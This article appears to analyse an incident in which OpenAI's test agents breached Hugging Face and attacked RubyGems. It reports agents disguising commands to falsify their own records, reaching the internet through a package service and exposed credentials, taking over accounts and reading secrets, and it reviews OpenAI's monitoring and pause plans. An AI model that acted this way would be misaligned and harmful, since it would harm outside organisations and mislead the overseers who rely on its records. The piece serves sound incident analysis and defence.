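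The agents also tried to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had disguised some commands as others, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from what the agents altered. Still, the finding is a good reason to keep a second record that an agent cannot change.

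These findings have limits. The researchers used AI agents for much of the reading and say such agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the researchers say they noted any important removals. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the study to July 7–13. Wijk and colleagues give a formal start date of June 26, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from July 7 or later. OpenAI's investigation process was outside their scope, so the account of the June 27 decision depends on OpenAI's own statements.

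### Earlier activity that outsiders found

More incidents emerged in September. *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* (Moon, 2026) reports that in May, agents under test attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff learned of the attack only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found it (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses*, 2026).

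The same article reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent unusual files to the company's servers as early as May 13. OpenAI replied that its report had already disclosed the May 13 event. The report does describe an agent using an exposed credential that day to look for a file, but researchers said the probing went further. OpenAI's timeline gives May 26 as the date of the earliest confirmed file written to an outside platform, and Wiedermann-Moeller's evidence could make that date almost two weeks earlier.

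Neither OpenAI nor the researchers found evidence that this probing led to a breach or was part of the July attack. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching it in May could have prevented the later intrusion. That is plausible, but OpenAI noticed related behaviour in May and June, and that was not enough to prevent the intrusion.

On its updates page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe activity of its kind that it has identified. Outsiders found some of the other cases first, so OpenAI's list may well be incomplete.

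### Existence, reach, activity and response

An inventory of AI agents would have done little to prevent the intrusion. OpenAI already knew which test it was running and could trace the June alert to it. An inventory could have helped more with the version that turned up on July 29, because responders needed a complete list to be sure they had stopped every related model. Hugging Face didn't know about the agents it faced, but they belonged to another company and would never have been in its inventory.

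OpenAI's larger mistake was underestimating what the agents could reach. It had blocked direct internet access, but the agents could still reach other systems through the package service and with credentials that strangers had left exposed online. A map of permissions would have missed the parts of this path that relied on unknown flaws. But OpenAI's own staff had observed the internet connection by May 26, so any later assessment of the agents' access should have included it.

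OpenAI had detailed activity records but did not connect them in time. Its response was even weaker. Staff let one evaluation continue after understanding the alert, restarted testing after the outage without realizing what the message board meant, and took more than five hours to begin stopping the runs on July 19.

### What OpenAI plans to change

OpenAI is expanding the use of monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions, and aims for them to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Its most relevant change is that the teams called to a serious alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

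On July 19, a pause within an hour of the 12:03 alert would have come well before the agents read the 956 secrets. The rule would probably have reversed the June 27 decision, since the responders knew the alert was real.

OpenAI is also building tools to stop evaluations by workload, agent type or task, and to end them automatically if nobody answers an alert. It plans to state who may pause an evaluation or isolate a system. Other changes limit the harm agents could do before anyone responds, including stronger isolation and a ban on direct or indirect internet access for high-risk tests, except through a restricted cache service.

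OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI judged the monitors on an incident it had already studied. It doesn't report how often the monitors would interrupt harmless research, which will affect whether staff keep following the 30-minute rule.

The plan does less about the problem that each company sees only part of what happened. It covers who decides when to notify affected parties, but OpenAI can notify only those it knows about. Tom Hegel, a researcher at SentinelOne, wants AI companies to release more data whenever their agents affect other organisations' systems. If OpenAI had published the addresses and accounts its agents used in May, Hugging Face could have searched its own logs for them before July.
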